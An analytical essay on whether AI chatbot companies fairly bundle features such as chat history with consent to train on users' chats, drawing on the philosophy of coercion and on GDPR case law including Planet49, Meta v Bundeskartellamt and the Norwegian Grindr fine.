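Some people who leave training on surely don't mind it. Ali and colleagues found users who dismissed privacy worries, including one who would have given OpenAI all their data to improve the chatbot. Another user, in the EU, resented being unable to opt in to a feature that privacy law had delayed. When Utz and colleagues showed visitors a cookie notice with two equally prominent buttons, more people accepted than declined. So the tiny number who ticked empty boxes doesn't mean that everyone else objected. Many would have said yes to a simple question but didn't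 care enough to tick anything.

However, other evidence suggests that people's choices don't always match what they want. After their experiment, Nouwens and colleagues showed the volunteers a picture of their answers and asked whether these matched what they ideally wanted. Of the 30 whose replies the paper breaks down, 11 disagreed and 11 agreed only somewhat. The most common explanation was the design of the pop-ups, and some had feared that a website would stop working if they refused. The Reddit study also describes users who dislike the collection of their data but have given up resisting it. One wrote that getting the latest technology meant having to "sell my soul/privacy". A company's statistics don't distinguish that person from someone who wanted to share everything.

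The objection is therefore right about some users, though nobody outside the companies can say how many. It doesn't justify treating silence as agreement, because a company that believes its users don't mind can ask them without preselecting a response, and those who don't mind would need only a few seconds to answer.

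## When is losing a feature a technical necessity, and when is it pressure?

Some features can't work without the data a user refuses to share, but companies also withhold features that would work without it. To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask whether the feature requires the company to store the user's data after answering a request, and whether it requires the company to train on that data.

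Losing a feature is a technical necessity only if the user has refused something the feature needs. A user who refuses storage will lose their chat history because the company can't display conversations it hasn't stored. But chat history doesn't depend on training, so if a user loses it for refusing only training, the company has chosen to withhold it.

Both questions are about how the feature works for one person. Google needed enormous amounts of text to build Gemini, but it already had a working model when it asked any particular user for their chats.

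### Applying the test

None of the features in Gemini's former bundle needed training on the user's own data, and a coding agent's search index doesn't need it either. These features differ in what the company has to store.

| Feature | What the company has to store | Where it works without training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | The conversations | ChatGPT, since April 2024 |
| Connected apps | Permission to open the app, and the retrieved text while the model answers | Gemini's phone calls and text messages, since July 2025 |
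| Remote browser tasks | Logins, instructions and progress so far | Cursor's cloud agents, a similar feature, in Privacy Mode |
| Memory | Facts about the user, or the chats that contain them | ChatGPT's memory |
| A coding agent's search index | A numerical version of the code, and file names | Cursor, in Privacy Mode |

Connected apps need the least stored data. If someone asks Gemini when their flight leaves, the software finds the booking in Gmail, gives the email to the model along with the question, and returns the answer. Google kept chats for 72 hours when the Keep activity setting was off, which was more than enough time for this. It also kept a record of which apps people had connected, since turning the setting back on restored Gemini's access to them. Google could therefore have looked up the flight for someone who refused training, but it didn't let Gemini use Gmail while the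 setting was off.

A newer feature raises the same problem. Eligible users can connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and other services so that Gemini can learn about their lives and tailor its answers. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists three uses for the data: personalising Gemini, doing things for the user, and improving Google's services "for everyone", which includes training generative models. Users connect their apps for only the first two of these uses.

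The remote browser needs more storage. It has to keep login cookies, so that users don't have to enter passwords at every step, and the details of any half-finished order. A record of its actions is also useful, because Google warns that Gemini can buy things by mistake. But Google managed the browser's data separately from the chats. According to its October notice, turning Keep activity off did not affect that data, although it stopped people from using the browser.

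Training would be a bad way to provide a memory feature. A company can store "allergic to peanuts" as a line of text, which the user can read, correct or delete. If it trained the shared model on that fact instead, the model might not recall it reliably, the user couldn't edit it, and the fact could turn up in an answer to someone else.

A search index works with an embedding model that doesn't change. When a programmer asks where the project calculates refunds, the tool turns the question into a list of numbers, compares it with the stored lists for each chunk of code, and opens the closest matches. The model learned to do this from other text, long before it processed the project. Retraining it would force the company to index every project again, because the old lists would no longer be comparable with new ones. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* makes the broader point that agents seem so capable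 partly because they can fetch the right files when they need them, which helps the user whether or not the company later trains on the session.

Google's product shows that a company can store data without training on it. Google stored audio and video recordings but left them out of training by default. It also stored transcripts of the phone calls Gemini made to restaurants and shops, and promised not to train on those at all. Nor did it train directly on the source files in people's notebooks. All of this happened within the same app, often under the same switch.

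Some features do need to learn from the user's data. Voice Match, which lets Gemini recognise a user's voice, relies on a model of that voice built from the user's recordings, so someone who refuses can't have the feature. But that is a small model of one speaker, and Google doesn't need to use the same recordings to train the model behind everyone's chatbot.

### Cost, safety and improvement through use

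Companies can reply that separate switches for storing chats and training on them require more engineering work than a single switch, which gives engineers only one setting to check. With two switches, every stored chat needs a label showing whether the company may train on it, and that label has to follow each copy through every system that handles it. A mistake would break a promise to users, so a cautious team might prefer not to store chats that users won't allow it to train on.

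This is a fair reason for a new product to launch with a crude switch. It is less convincing after several years, or for a company that already keeps business customers' chats out of training. OpenAI's web form separated chat history from training in 2023. Google's announcement in November confirms that Gemini's history never needed training either. The announcement doesn't include what the separation cost, or whether Google had waited because of the cost or because it wanted the data.

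Safety is a stronger reply. A company may need to store chats to detect abuse, and Google also mentions updating its safety classifiers, the programs that recognise harmful requests. Engineers improve these programs with examples of real misuse, so safety can require some training. This could justify training on flagged chats, even from people who refuse. But if the need is real, it applies to every user, and a company can't meet it by taking away some people's history. Google now treats safety this way, keeping chats for about two months even with history off. Aubard reports that Google's stated reasons were answering users, handling feedback and keeping its services safe. None of these requires people to allow training in return for their history.

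Companies can also argue that features improve only because people use them. A coding agent gets better at fixing tests when its developers learn from thousands of sessions in which it failed. If everybody refused, later versions might well be worse. People who refuse therefore benefit from data that others provide, which can look like free-riding.

The argument shows that a company needs data from enough people, not that it needs data from everyone. One person's refusal makes no noticeable difference to the agent. Fairness might still require everyone to contribute, but the companies don't apply that rule to banks and law firms, which get the same improved models and contribute nothing by default. A stronger worry is that if most Welsh speakers or most nurses refuse, the model may serve those groups badly, even with plenty of data from everyone else. But a company could ask these groups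 for help, or pay them, before withholding features from everyone who refuses.

### Threats, offers and baselines

A company can fairly tie a feature to consent even when the feature doesn't technically need the data. A newspaper doesn't need a reader's email address to show an article, but few readers feel wronged if the site asks for one in return for free access. Fairness depends largely on whether the company is making an offer or a threat.

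A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Kiener explains in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that both definitions depend on a *baseline*, the situation we compare the proposal with. In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished the baseline of what would normally happen from the baseline of what morality requires.

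Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every morning and promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain thing. The proposal is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed, which is no beatings and no slavery. Nozick chose the baseline that the recipient would prefer, so he counted the proposal as a threat. Critics objected that this gives too much weight to the recipient's preferences.

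Suppose a chatbot has always saved its users' history, and the company announces that from next month only people who allow training will keep it. Those who refuse will be worse off than before, but Harry Frankfurt argued that this isn't enough to make a proposal a threat. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, he pointed out that a merchant who raises prices also leaves customers worse off, but is only making them a poorer offer.

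The comparison with the merchant works for some users and not others. A shopper can go to another shop and lose nothing, but someone with two years of chats could lose work they built up under the old terms. A company that gave fair notice and let people take their chats would be acting much like the merchant. A company that took the history away from a subscriber halfway through a prepaid year would be withholding something the subscriber had already bought, which is a threat by either of Nozick's baselines.

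People who had always refused training never had Gemini's remote browser, so they lost nothing when Google made it available only to those with Keep activity on. Google was making them an offer, unless they were already entitled to the browser. Free users probably weren't, but subscribers whose plan was supposed to include it have a better claim.

Even an offer can be objectionable if it links things that should be kept separate. Kiener describes a view on which a proposal is illegitimate when someone links an act they are free to do with an unrelated demand. In one example, a person threatens to report another's crimes unless they join a clinical trial. Reporting crimes and running trials are both acceptable, but linking them puts undue pressure on the person. Losing a remote browser is trivial by comparison, but the technical test still matters morally because it shows whether the demand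 is related to the feature. If the browser needed to train on users' data, the demand would follow from the feature. It doesn't, so Google has to justify the link in some other way.

David Zimmerman argued that an offer can coerce if the person making it keeps the recipient from something better, as when an employer offers a badly paid job and also stops the worker from looking elsewhere. By that standard, a chatbot company would come closer to coercing its users if it made old chats hard to move to a competitor.

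A discount for sharing data is the easiest bundle to classify as an offer rather than pressure, provided the company hasn't inflated the full price. For a product with no earlier price, a sensible baseline is what the company would charge if it couldn't train on anyone's data. Anything above that is a penalty for people who refuse, though outsiders can rarely find out whether they are being charged one.

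Companies can also shift the baseline of what normally happens. McNeal writes that it is "fairly safe to assume" that AI companies train on people's data, and describes this as a trade-off users often have to accept. Once people expect this, any product that lets them refuse looks generous. This is a good reason to prefer the moral baseline, but people disagree about what it includes. Taking features away from users who refuse is a threat if they are entitled to keep their chats out of training without losing anything, but an ordinary condition of the deal if they aren't.

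In his 1987 book on coercion, Alan Wertheimer also used a moral baseline but added a second condition. The proposal must be wrongful, and the victim must be justified in giving in to it. According to *Notes to Coercion*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that several baselines were useful and that the choice between them depends on what is at issue. A historian of the industry might ask what was normal in 2024, while someone who wants to know whether a user's agreement counts should ask what the company owed that user.

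Not every threat cancels consent. Kiener gives the example of threatening to break someone's windows unless they agree to something. The threat is wrong, but it may be too slight to invalidate the agreement, since the victim may be able to escape it or demand compensation afterwards. Most lost features are probably no more serious than a broken window, and users can copy their important chats into a document. So it is more accurate to say that Gemini's bundle pressured people than that it coerced them. Pressure can still be unfair, and European law can invalidate consent for much less than coercion.

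### The case for paying with data

A company has no duty to give anyone a free chatbot. Each answer costs it money, and a user who pays nothing can provide data that makes the next version better. Many people would gladly accept that exchange. For a student who can't spare 20 euros a month, a good free tutor may be worth far more than keeping algebra questions out of a training dataset. If a regulator banned the exchange to protect privacy, the company might cut the free plan, and the student would lose the tutor.

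The benefits also reach other people. Google says it uses chats to make answers safer and more accurate, and to learn which model should handle which question. Hundreds of millions of people may benefit, though each gives up little. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman notes that some philosophers would include such general benefits in the moral baseline, not just people's rights. On their view, the value of better models would affect whether the bundle was a threat.

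Defenders of free markets and freedom of contract generally hold that a deal made without force or fraud is voluntary, even if one side dislikes the terms. On this view, adults can decide what their own chats are worth to them, and those who object can go elsewhere. Competition may even have worked here, since Gemini's rivals offered separate settings and Google eventually did too.

These arguments are strongest for free users who understand the deal and weakest for subscribers. The person who complained in *Feature Request* was already paying Google and still had to choose between "project context" and privacy. If data is payment for the service, this subscriber was paying twice. Data is also an odd kind of payment because nobody states the price. Subscribers know what 20 euros is worth and can stop paying next month, but they can't tell what a year of chats is worth or remove those chats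 from a finished model. People also often hand over data that isn't theirs, such as an employer's code.

Free access doesn't currently seem to depend on users sharing their data for training, since free ChatGPT users can refuse and keep every feature. OpenAI may be able to afford this only because most people don't refuse. If so, that would be a reason to ask more people to share, or to show more ads, before charging the few who refuse.

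Freedom of contract also assumes that both sides can bargain and that both know the terms. Large banks got Anthropic to redesign its safety monitoring, but an individual can only accept the terms or leave. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* suggests that programmers could gain some bargaining power by pooling their session records and selling them to AI companies, though they would first have to find a way to remove private information. Few customers will read the six documents that King and colleagues needed to understand OpenAI's terms before asking a chatbot a routine question.

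Charging for refusal would also make privacy depend on income. If refusing costs 10 euros a month, a well-paid lawyer will pay it without much thought, while someone asking a chatbot how to deal with debt collectors may not be able to. Poorer people's troubles would then make up a larger share of the training data, and poorer people would bear more of the risk if a model revealed something from it. This is a reason to keep refusal free on free plans wherever the company can afford to, rather than to abolish those plans, which give the same people real benefits such as a free tutor.

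### Solove's doubt about consent

Even if a company asked about training on a separate screen, with two equal buttons, and took nothing away from people who refused, the American legal scholar Daniel Solove would still doubt that a yes meant much. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he argues that consent to the use of personal data is usually a fiction. American companies often treat silence as agreement, though silence is no evidence of it. Europe's demand for an explicit yes is better in theory, but people face requests from too many organisations to consider each one, and even experts can't predict what an algorithm will later do with the data.

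Training is a good example of the last problem. Even with a clearer consent button, a woman who agrees today to share her chats about a custody dispute can't know what models the company will build from them, whether one will repeat a detail, or who will own the company by then.

Solove would keep consent in the law, because the alternative is often for someone else to decide on people's behalf. He proposes treating most consent as "murky", somewhere between real consent and none. Murky consent would give a company only weak, limited permission, which regulators could overturn. The company would also have duties that people couldn't waive by clicking "agree", such as being loyal to those whose data it holds, not defeating their reasonable expectations, and not exposing them to unreasonable risk.

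Even if all consent is defective, bundling still matters because it is a defect companies can fix. Nobody can tell users what a model will do in five years, but a company can immediately stop taking chat history away from users who refuse training. Solove's duties would also apply to bundles directly, since a user who turns on history to find old chats doesn't reasonably expect to be agreeing to training.

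His proposal would disadvantage people who understand the exchange and want it. If a programmer has read the terms and is happy to allow training on their sessions in return for a cheaper subscription, their agreement would count for less than it should, because regulators would assume that most people in that position hadn't read the terms.

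## When does European law treat consent tied to a service as freely given?

Under European law, a company that relies on consent to use people's data must prove that they gave it freely. This is usually hard to prove when the company ties consent to a service. It may still be possible, and lawyers disagree about how far the GDPR allows it.

### The wording of the GDPR

Article 4(11) requires consent to be "freely given", specific, informed and unambiguous, but doesn't explain what "freely given" means. Most of the explanation is in Article 7 and two *recitals*, the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles and give the reasons for them.

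Article 7(3) requires the company to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it, and to tell people before they agree that they can withdraw at any time. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. If a student consents to training in March and withdraws in June, the company's use of her chats in April was still lawful, provided her consent was valid.

Article 7(4) deals with *conditionality*, which means making a service depend on consent to data processing that the service doesn't need. A grocery delivery company needs its customers' addresses, so it can turn away someone who won't give one. If it also turns away customers who won't let it sell their shopping lists to advertisers, Article 7(4) applies. Anyone judging whether the customers who agreed to the sale did so freely must then take "utmost account" of the condition.

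According to recital 42, consent isn't free if people have no genuine choice, or if they can't refuse or withdraw it without *detriment*, meaning a disadvantage that results from doing so. Under recital 43, companies shouldn't rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power between them and the person. Under the same recital, consent is presumed not to be free if people can't agree to different uses separately when that would be appropriate, or if they must consent to get a service that could be provided without that consent.

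### The regulators' four questions

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national data protection authorities agree on common guidance, groups these rules under four questions in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). The guidelines don't bind courts, but the national authorities that agreed on them also investigate companies and impose fines.

*Imbalance of power* matters because people can't easily say no to someone they depend on. The EDPB doubts that employees can freely consent to cameras that monitor them at work, but it accepts employees' consent when refusing has no adverse consequences. If a film crew comes to an office, staff can freely agree to appear in the background as long as the employer gives those who refuse equivalent desks elsewhere. Imbalances can also arise outside work and government, and the EDPB warns that a risk of substantial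 extra costs can make consent invalid.

The EDPB assesses *conditionality* by asking what the contract covers and which data are necessary to perform it. If a company makes the service depend on consent to anything further, the EDPB expects that consent to be valid only in "highly exceptional" cases. The company can avoid the problem by offering a genuinely equivalent service without the extra data use. It has to offer this service itself, because if a competitor's service counted, a customer's consent could become invalid when the competitor changed its product.

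*Granularity* means that people can agree to one purpose and refuse another. Suppose a retailer makes a single request for permission to send marketing emails and to share customers' details with other companies in its group. The EDPB considers that consent invalid, even though some customers would have agreed to both.

The loss of features is most relevant to the question of *detriment*. The EDPB treats a downgraded service as a sign of detriment, but it doesn't rule out every incentive. The table gives its main examples.

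| Example | What people lose if they refuse or withdraw | The EDPB's view |
|---|---|---|
| A photo-editing app wants location data, partly for advertising | The whole app | Consent not free |
| A bank wants to let other companies use payment details for marketing | The account, or the lower fee | Consent not free |
| A lifestyle app wants movement data that it doesn't need | Some of the app's functions | Detriment, so consent was never valid |
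| A fashion retailer tailors its discounts to shopping habits | Tailored discounts, though general ones continue | No detriment |
| A magazine offers early access to make-up to readers who join its mailing list | Early access, though the products go on sale soon | No detriment |

The lifestyle app could have worked just as well without the movement data, which its owner wanted only for learning about users. The discounts are different because the retailer can't tailor them without knowing what a customer buys. The make-up example is more lenient. The magazine could post a reader her lipstick without sending her advertising all year, but if she refuses the advertising, she loses only the chance to buy the lipstick early.

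The guidelines are less clear about small losses. In one passage the EDPB wants companies to prove that withdrawing consent leaves people no worse off, while in others it refers to "significant negative consequences". A company that withheld a trivial feature could fail the first standard but meet the second.

### What the Court of Justice has decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) makes the final decision on what the GDPR means. Its *Planet49* judgment (2019) concerned an online lottery that a German gaming company ran in 2013. Entrants saw two checkboxes. To take part, they had to tick the empty one, which allowed sponsors to contact them with offers. The other was already ticked and allowed the company to track their browsing with advertising cookies.

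The CJEU held that people don't consent by leaving a pre-ticked box ticked, since they may not have read the text or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery wasn't consent to cookies either, because consent must relate specifically to the data use in question. The empty box raised the question of whether consent tied to a service is freely given, but the German court hadn't asked about it, so the CJEU left it open.

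Anthropic's 2025 pop-up also combined a training switch that was already on with an "Accept" button for new terms. If Anthropic had relied on consent in Europe, pressing "Accept" without touching the switch would not have counted as consent to training.

The CJEU's *Orange România* (2020) dealt with a mobile phone company that kept copies of customers' identity documents. Its contracts stated that customers had agreed to this, but the sales staff had ticked the consent box themselves. Orange argued that customers had agreed aloud first. It also accepted customers who refused, but its contracts didn't say that customers could refuse, and anyone who did had to sign an extra form recording the refusal.

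The CJEU held that Orange had to prove its customers had validly consented. A signed contract doesn't prove consent if the company ticked the consent box, if the terms could mislead customers into thinking they had to consent to get a phone contract, or if requiring an extra form to refuse unduly interferes with their freedom to do so. The CJEU left the Romanian court to check the facts.

Under *Orange România*, a chatbot company that relied on consent couldn't treat users' agreement as free or informed if it left them to guess whether they could refuse training and still have the service. Some Reddit users believed that refusing training had made them lose voice chat. ChatGPT users also once had to fill out a web form to refuse training without losing their history, a hurdle much like Orange's. If a company had turned the training switch on itself, a server log showing that it was on wouldn't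 be enough to prove consent.

*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) dealt more directly with tying. Germany's competition authority had objected to Facebook's terms, under which Meta collected users' data from its other services and from outside websites and apps, then linked it to their Facebook accounts. A German court asked the CJEU whether users could freely consent to this when Facebook dominated the market.

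The CJEU ruled that dominance doesn't rule out valid consent but is an important factor. Meta has to prove that the consent was free. Users must be able to keep using Facebook while refusing particular data uses that aren't necessary for the contract. Meta must therefore offer them, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative" without those uses. The CJEU also thought users should be able to consent separately to the use of their data from Facebook and the use of their data from elsewhere.

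The judgment also sets a strict test for when data use is necessary to perform a contract. The use must be "objectively indispensable" to a purpose integral to the service, with no workable, less intrusive alternative. It isn't enough for the use to be helpful or mentioned in the contract. Personalised content, for instance, did not appear necessary for a social network. But the CJEU did not explain when a fee is necessary or how much is appropriate, and it left the German court to decide whether Facebook's users had consented freely.

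### Is tying nearly banned, or one factor among several?

Lawyers read Article 7(4) of the GDPR in two ways. Under the strict reading, it comes close to banning companies from making a service conditional on consent to data processing that the service doesn't need. Under the flexible reading, such a condition is strong evidence that consent wasn't freely given, but other facts can outweigh it.

The strict reading rests mainly on the presumption in recital 43. If consent isn't free until the company shows otherwise, the company needs an unusual reason to win. The phrase "utmost account" also supports this reading, because few other factors could outweigh one that must be given that much weight. The EDPB takes the strict reading, arguing that data protection is a fundamental right, so a company can't use a contract to trade a service for personal data, directly or indirectly.

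Defenders of the flexible reading can reply that lawmakers could have declared tied consent invalid in Article 7(4), but only told courts and regulators what to consider. The presumption appears in a recital, which has no legal force of its own, although the CJEU often uses recitals to interpret the articles.

The words "inter alia" ("among other things") in Article 7(4) can support either side. The EDPB thinks they extend the rule to other kinds of pressure. On the flexible reading, they mean that tying is only one of several factors in deciding whether consent is freely given.

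Advocate General Maciej Szpunar supported the flexible reading in *Planet49*. An advocate general gives the CJEU's judges non-binding advice before they rule. Szpunar concluded from the words "utmost account" that the ban on bundling is "not absolute". He even suggested that the lottery needed the sponsors' access to entrants, since people took part by "selling" their data.

That suggestion would let companies escape the rule too easily. A chatbot company could describe its free plan as a programme for training AI and then argue that the plan needs everyone's chats. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* makes this argument much harder, because merely writing a data use into the contract doesn't make it necessary. A lottery that exists to collect addresses may still differ from a chatbot that people use to get answers.

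The phrase about a fee best supports the flexible reading. The law professor Nettesheim takes the judgment to mean that people choose freely if they have different but equivalent offers. Kuenzler, in *Meta's peculiar acumen*, reads it as allowing dominant social media companies to offer a paid version to users who refuse data processing. The IAPP's *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms*, an article for privacy professionals, describes an "apparent endorsement" of the model in which users either consent or pay.

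The flexible reading seems slightly better on the wording alone, because a rule that requires people to weigh a factor is not a ban. Even on that reading, companies must prove that consent was free, and a company whose feature doesn't need the data has little to support its claim that it was.

### Applying the test to chat history

Suppose a chatbot company uses one switch to control both chat history and training, as Gemini did, and relies on consent for the training. (Most providers claim a different legal basis, as Google did for typed chats.) If the switch is on by default, then under *Planet49* people who leave it on haven't consented.

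A better-designed version is harder to judge. Marta, who is writing a thesis in Lisbon, opens a new account with the switch off. On one screen, the company asks whether she wants to save her chats and help improve its models, explains both uses clearly, and offers two equal buttons. She wants to find her notes again next month, so she agrees.

It is arguable whether there is an *imbalance of power* between Marta and the company. She has no old chats to lose and can choose among several good chatbots. Someone with two years of work in an account is in a weaker position. A dominant company is more likely to have too much power over its users, but the CJEU hasn't held that dominance is required. *Pre-formulated declarations of data subject consent* explores whether competition law could help identify a clear imbalance. An imbalance of power alone probably wouldn't invalidate the consent of a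 new user whose chatbot has strong competitors.

On *conditionality*, chat history clearly doesn't need training, since ChatGPT has a separate switch for each. The company also can't defend itself by telling Marta to use ChatGPT, because the EDPB requires the company to provide the alternative.

It is less certain that the company has made a "service" conditional on Marta's consent. She can refuse and still chat, whereas the CJEU objected to making people give up Facebook entirely. But the CJEU also held that when a contract covers several services that can work independently, what data is necessary must be assessed separately for each. By that approach, chat history is a service that Marta can get only by allowing training. This is an argument by analogy, because the CJEU was discussing a different legal basis, which covers data needed to perform a contract. The analogy seems sound, because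 otherwise a company could tie consent to every useful feature except basic chat.

*Granularity* is the company's weakest point. Saving chats for Marta and training a model for everyone are different purposes, and she can't accept one without the other. Under *Planet49*, the company can't infer consent to training from her wish to keep her notes, and the switch can't record whether she wants both. That remains true even if, as the company might argue, it needs no consent to save her chats because she asked for that feature, which would leave only one consent and nothing to separate. The lack of a separate choice would probably be enough to invalidate her consent, whichever reading of Article 7(4) is right.

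It is less clear whether human review needs separate consent. The GDPR lets one consent cover several activities that serve the same purpose. If employees read chats only to improve the model, the company could argue that review and training serve the same purpose. A user who accepts training but objects to strangers reading her chats might then have no right to a separate setting for review. She would have a stronger case if the reviewers also read chats for an unrelated purpose, such as market research.

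The *detriment* is fairly clear under the EDPB's guidelines, though the CJEU hasn't ruled on the loss of a single feature. Marta is much like the user of the lifestyle app, who lost functions that didn't need her data. Chat history differs from tailored discounts, the comparison the company would prefer, because it works without training, while the discounts require the data that customers refuse to share.

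The answer could change if people who refused training lost less. If the company gave everyone chat history but let people who allowed training try a new remote browser two weeks early, the offer would resemble the make-up preview. It would probably be a permissible incentive, provided the company asked about training separately and released the browser to everyone soon afterwards. The comparison would no longer hold if everyone else had to wait two years.

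Marta must also be able to withdraw her consent. She can turn the switch off as easily as she turned it on, so the company seems to meet that part of Article 7(3). But the company then won't save her new chats, so withdrawing leaves her worse off. The EDPB concluded that the lifestyle app's users had never validly consented and that its owner had to delete the movement data. If regulators treated Marta's chats the same way, the company would have been training on her thesis notes without valid consent from the first day, and it couldn't rely on the rule that withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful.

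### What a paid plan would change

Suppose the company keeps one switch for both history and training on its free plan, but sells a plan with history and no training for 8 euros a month, an option Gemini's subscribers never had. Marta can then get history from the same company without allowing training. The company's best argument on conditionality would be based on the phrase about "an appropriate fee".

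The argument is still far from certain. The CJEU was considering a social network that earned its money from personalised advertising, so users who refused it could reduce the income that paid for the service. A chatbot company also loses something when Marta refuses training, but storing her chats costs about the same either way. The company would have to explain why it needs any fee. It could reply that free users provide their data in exchange for the service, but that comes close to a use of consent that the EDPB rules out.

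The price of refusing also matters. In its 2020 guidelines, the EDPB listed a higher bank fee among the consequences that can make consent invalid. The CJEU's later judgment shows that a fee doesn't always do so, but 8 euros could still be too much for a student who only wants to find her notes. A fee that only covered the company's extra costs would be easier to defend.

The paid plan must also be equivalent to the free one. If the cheapest plan without training costs 20 euros because it includes better models and more messages, Marta has to buy things she doesn't want to refuse training. The company could argue that she gets more than an equivalent service, but she can't get only the free plan's features without training. A small add-on that removes only the training would fit the judgment better.

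Even with a paid plan available, the switch on the free plan still records two decisions as one. The company could fix this by asking Marta directly whether it may train on her chats, and telling her that history is free if she agrees and costs 2 euros a month if she doesn't. If she said yes, she would clearly be agreeing to training, and the remaining dispute would be whether the fee left her free to refuse.

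In that case, the outcome could depend on which of the two readings of Article 7(4) applies. On the strict reading, the company is charging Marta for refusing something that chat history doesn't need, and 2 euros is hardly an exceptional justification. On the flexible reading, her consent may still be freely given if the fee is small and the paid service is equivalent. The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) casts doubt on offering only a choice between agreeing and paying, but it covers only large online platforms and behavioural advertising, so it doesn't settle what a chatbot company may charge.

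## How have European regulators and courts ruled on bundled consent?

Most European rulings on bundled consent are about advertising. Companies have usually lost, often because one click covered several uses of data or because people who refused had no proper alternative. They have seldom lost just because they asked for consent in return for something.

| Case | What refusal cost | Finding | Sanction and appeal |
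|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: a newsletter (2018) | The newsletter | The company could tie it to advertising, but its request was too vague | The highest civil court restored a ban on using the data |
| France: Google accounts (2019) | Extra clicks | Consent was neither informed nor specific | €50 million; Google lost its appeal in 2020 |
| Austria: *Der Standard* (2018–2025) | €6 a month in 2018 | The newspaper could charge, but couldn't ask for one consent to everything | A finding of breach; a court agreed in 2025 |
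| Norway: Grindr (2021–2025) | The app | Consent was not free, specific or informed | 65 million kroner, about €6 million; Grindr lost three appeals |
| EU: Meta (2025) | A monthly fee | Meta offered no equivalent service that used less data | €200 million; apparently no court ruling on the fine yet |

### An Italian newsletter

An Italian company offered a free email newsletter on subjects such as finance and tax. To subscribe, readers had to tick a box agreeing to the use of their data. Only those who followed a link learned that the company would also use their data for promotional messages, including messages from other companies. Italy's data protection authority banned this use. A lower court sided with the company, but in July 2018 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, restored the ban.

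The court's reasoning favoured companies more than the result did. It held that a website may turn away people who reject advertising if those people can replace the service or give it up without serious sacrifice. Readers could find tax news elsewhere, so the company could make advertising a condition. But readers had to agree specifically to the advertising, knowing what kinds of products it would promote, and ticking a box beside a general sentence about data didn't show that they had.

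The court applied Italy's older privacy code, so the ruling is a weak guide to the GDPR. The EDPB has since rejected the argument that consent can count as freely given because users could choose a competitor's service instead.

### Google's single agreement in France

In May 2018, as the GDPR took effect, the campaign groups noyb and La Quadrature du Net complained about Google to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The CNIL followed the steps of someone setting up an Android phone and creating a Google account. The user had to accept Google's terms and agree to the uses of their information that Google described. Personalised advertising was on by default, and the user had to open "More options" before they could turn it off.

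The CNIL found that users couldn't understand what they were agreeing to. Google had spread the explanation over several documents, and some details took five or six steps to reach. The consent wasn't specific either, because one agreement covered every purpose for which Google relied on consent, from personalised advertising to speech recognition. France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, rejected Google's appeal in June 2020.

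These users had to make an effort to refuse personalised advertising, but they lost nothing by refusing, so the case is about how Google asked for consent. Even so, a company that can't use one agreement for both advertising and speech recognition will struggle to defend a single switch that controls both chat history and training.

### An Austrian newspaper's consent-or-pay wall

The Austrian daily *Der Standard* successfully defended its fee for readers who refused tracking, but not its request for consent. From 2018, readers of its website could accept advertising cookies or pay for a version without advertisements or tracking. Austria's data protection authority rejected a reader's complaint that year. It reasoned that refusing had no serious consequences, because a reader could pay a modest price or read another newspaper.

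noyb brought a new complaint in 2021. Two years later the authority still accepted that a newspaper may offer a paid alternative, but it found that readers who didn't pay had to agree to several purposes at once, including advertising and audience analysis. They needed a way to accept some and refuse others. The Federal Administrative Court agreed in August 2025.

Letting readers consent to each purpose separately is hard to combine with a consent-or-pay wall. If readers could refuse advertising without paying, few would pay. But if refusing any single purpose triggered the fee, readers would have to accept every purpose to avoid it. A chatbot company could avoid this problem by charging users for refusing training but not for refusing other purposes.

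### Grindr

Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual, transgender and queer people, showed new users its whole privacy policy and asked them to press "Accept" or "Cancel". Anyone who pressed "Cancel" couldn't register. Users who accepted let Grindr send advertising companies their location, age and gender, along with an identifier showing that they used the app. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, one of these companies had 160 partners, one of which reserved the right to share data with 4,000 more.

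In January 2020, the Norwegian Consumer Council complained about Grindr to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. Datatilsynet's *Administrative fine* (2021) found fault with Grindr's consent process on granularity, conditionality and detriment. The consent wasn't granular because users had to accept all the purposes in the privacy policy together, and one version listed 25. Access to the app was also conditional on consent to behavioural advertising, which is based on a record of what people do. Grindr had argued that the app would "still work equally well" without such advertising, so the service didn't need the data. The detriment was that users who refused lost the whole app.

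Grindr replied that people could avoid the data sharing by paying for a premium version. But users saw that offer only after accepting the policy, and Grindr advertised the premium version for its extra features without making clear that it also stopped the sharing. Datatilsynet didn't consider the free and premium versions equivalent, and thought the price, about 360 dollars a year, could deter people with less money.

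Grindr also pointed to the phone's advertising setting. Users had to read a policy of more than 3,700 words to find out about it, then leave the app, change the setting for every app on the phone, return and press "Accept". Even then, Grindr sometimes sent the data, with a signal that the user had opted out. Datatilsynet noted that the advertising companies could ignore the signal.

Another defence relied on a ruling by France's Council of State, which had struck down the CNIL's blanket ban on *cookie walls*, which shut out visitors who refuse cookies. Datatilsynet answered that the court had objected only to regulators imposing such a general ban through non-binding guidance. The court had left in place the CNIL's rule that people must be able to consent to each purpose separately.

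Datatilsynet proposed fining Grindr 100 million kroner, then reduced the fine to 65 million. An appeals board upheld the decision in 2023, and Oslo's district court later did the same (Oslo tingrett, 2024). In October 2025 the Borgarting Court of Appeal also ruled against Grindr (Norwegian Consumer Council, *Grindr loses appeal*, 2025). In a passage quoted by PPC Land, the court found "no real freedom of choice" because nobody could use the app without agreeing to the sharing. Grindr had also argued that its practices were normal in the industry, but the court thought widespread violations made a deterrent fine more necessary.

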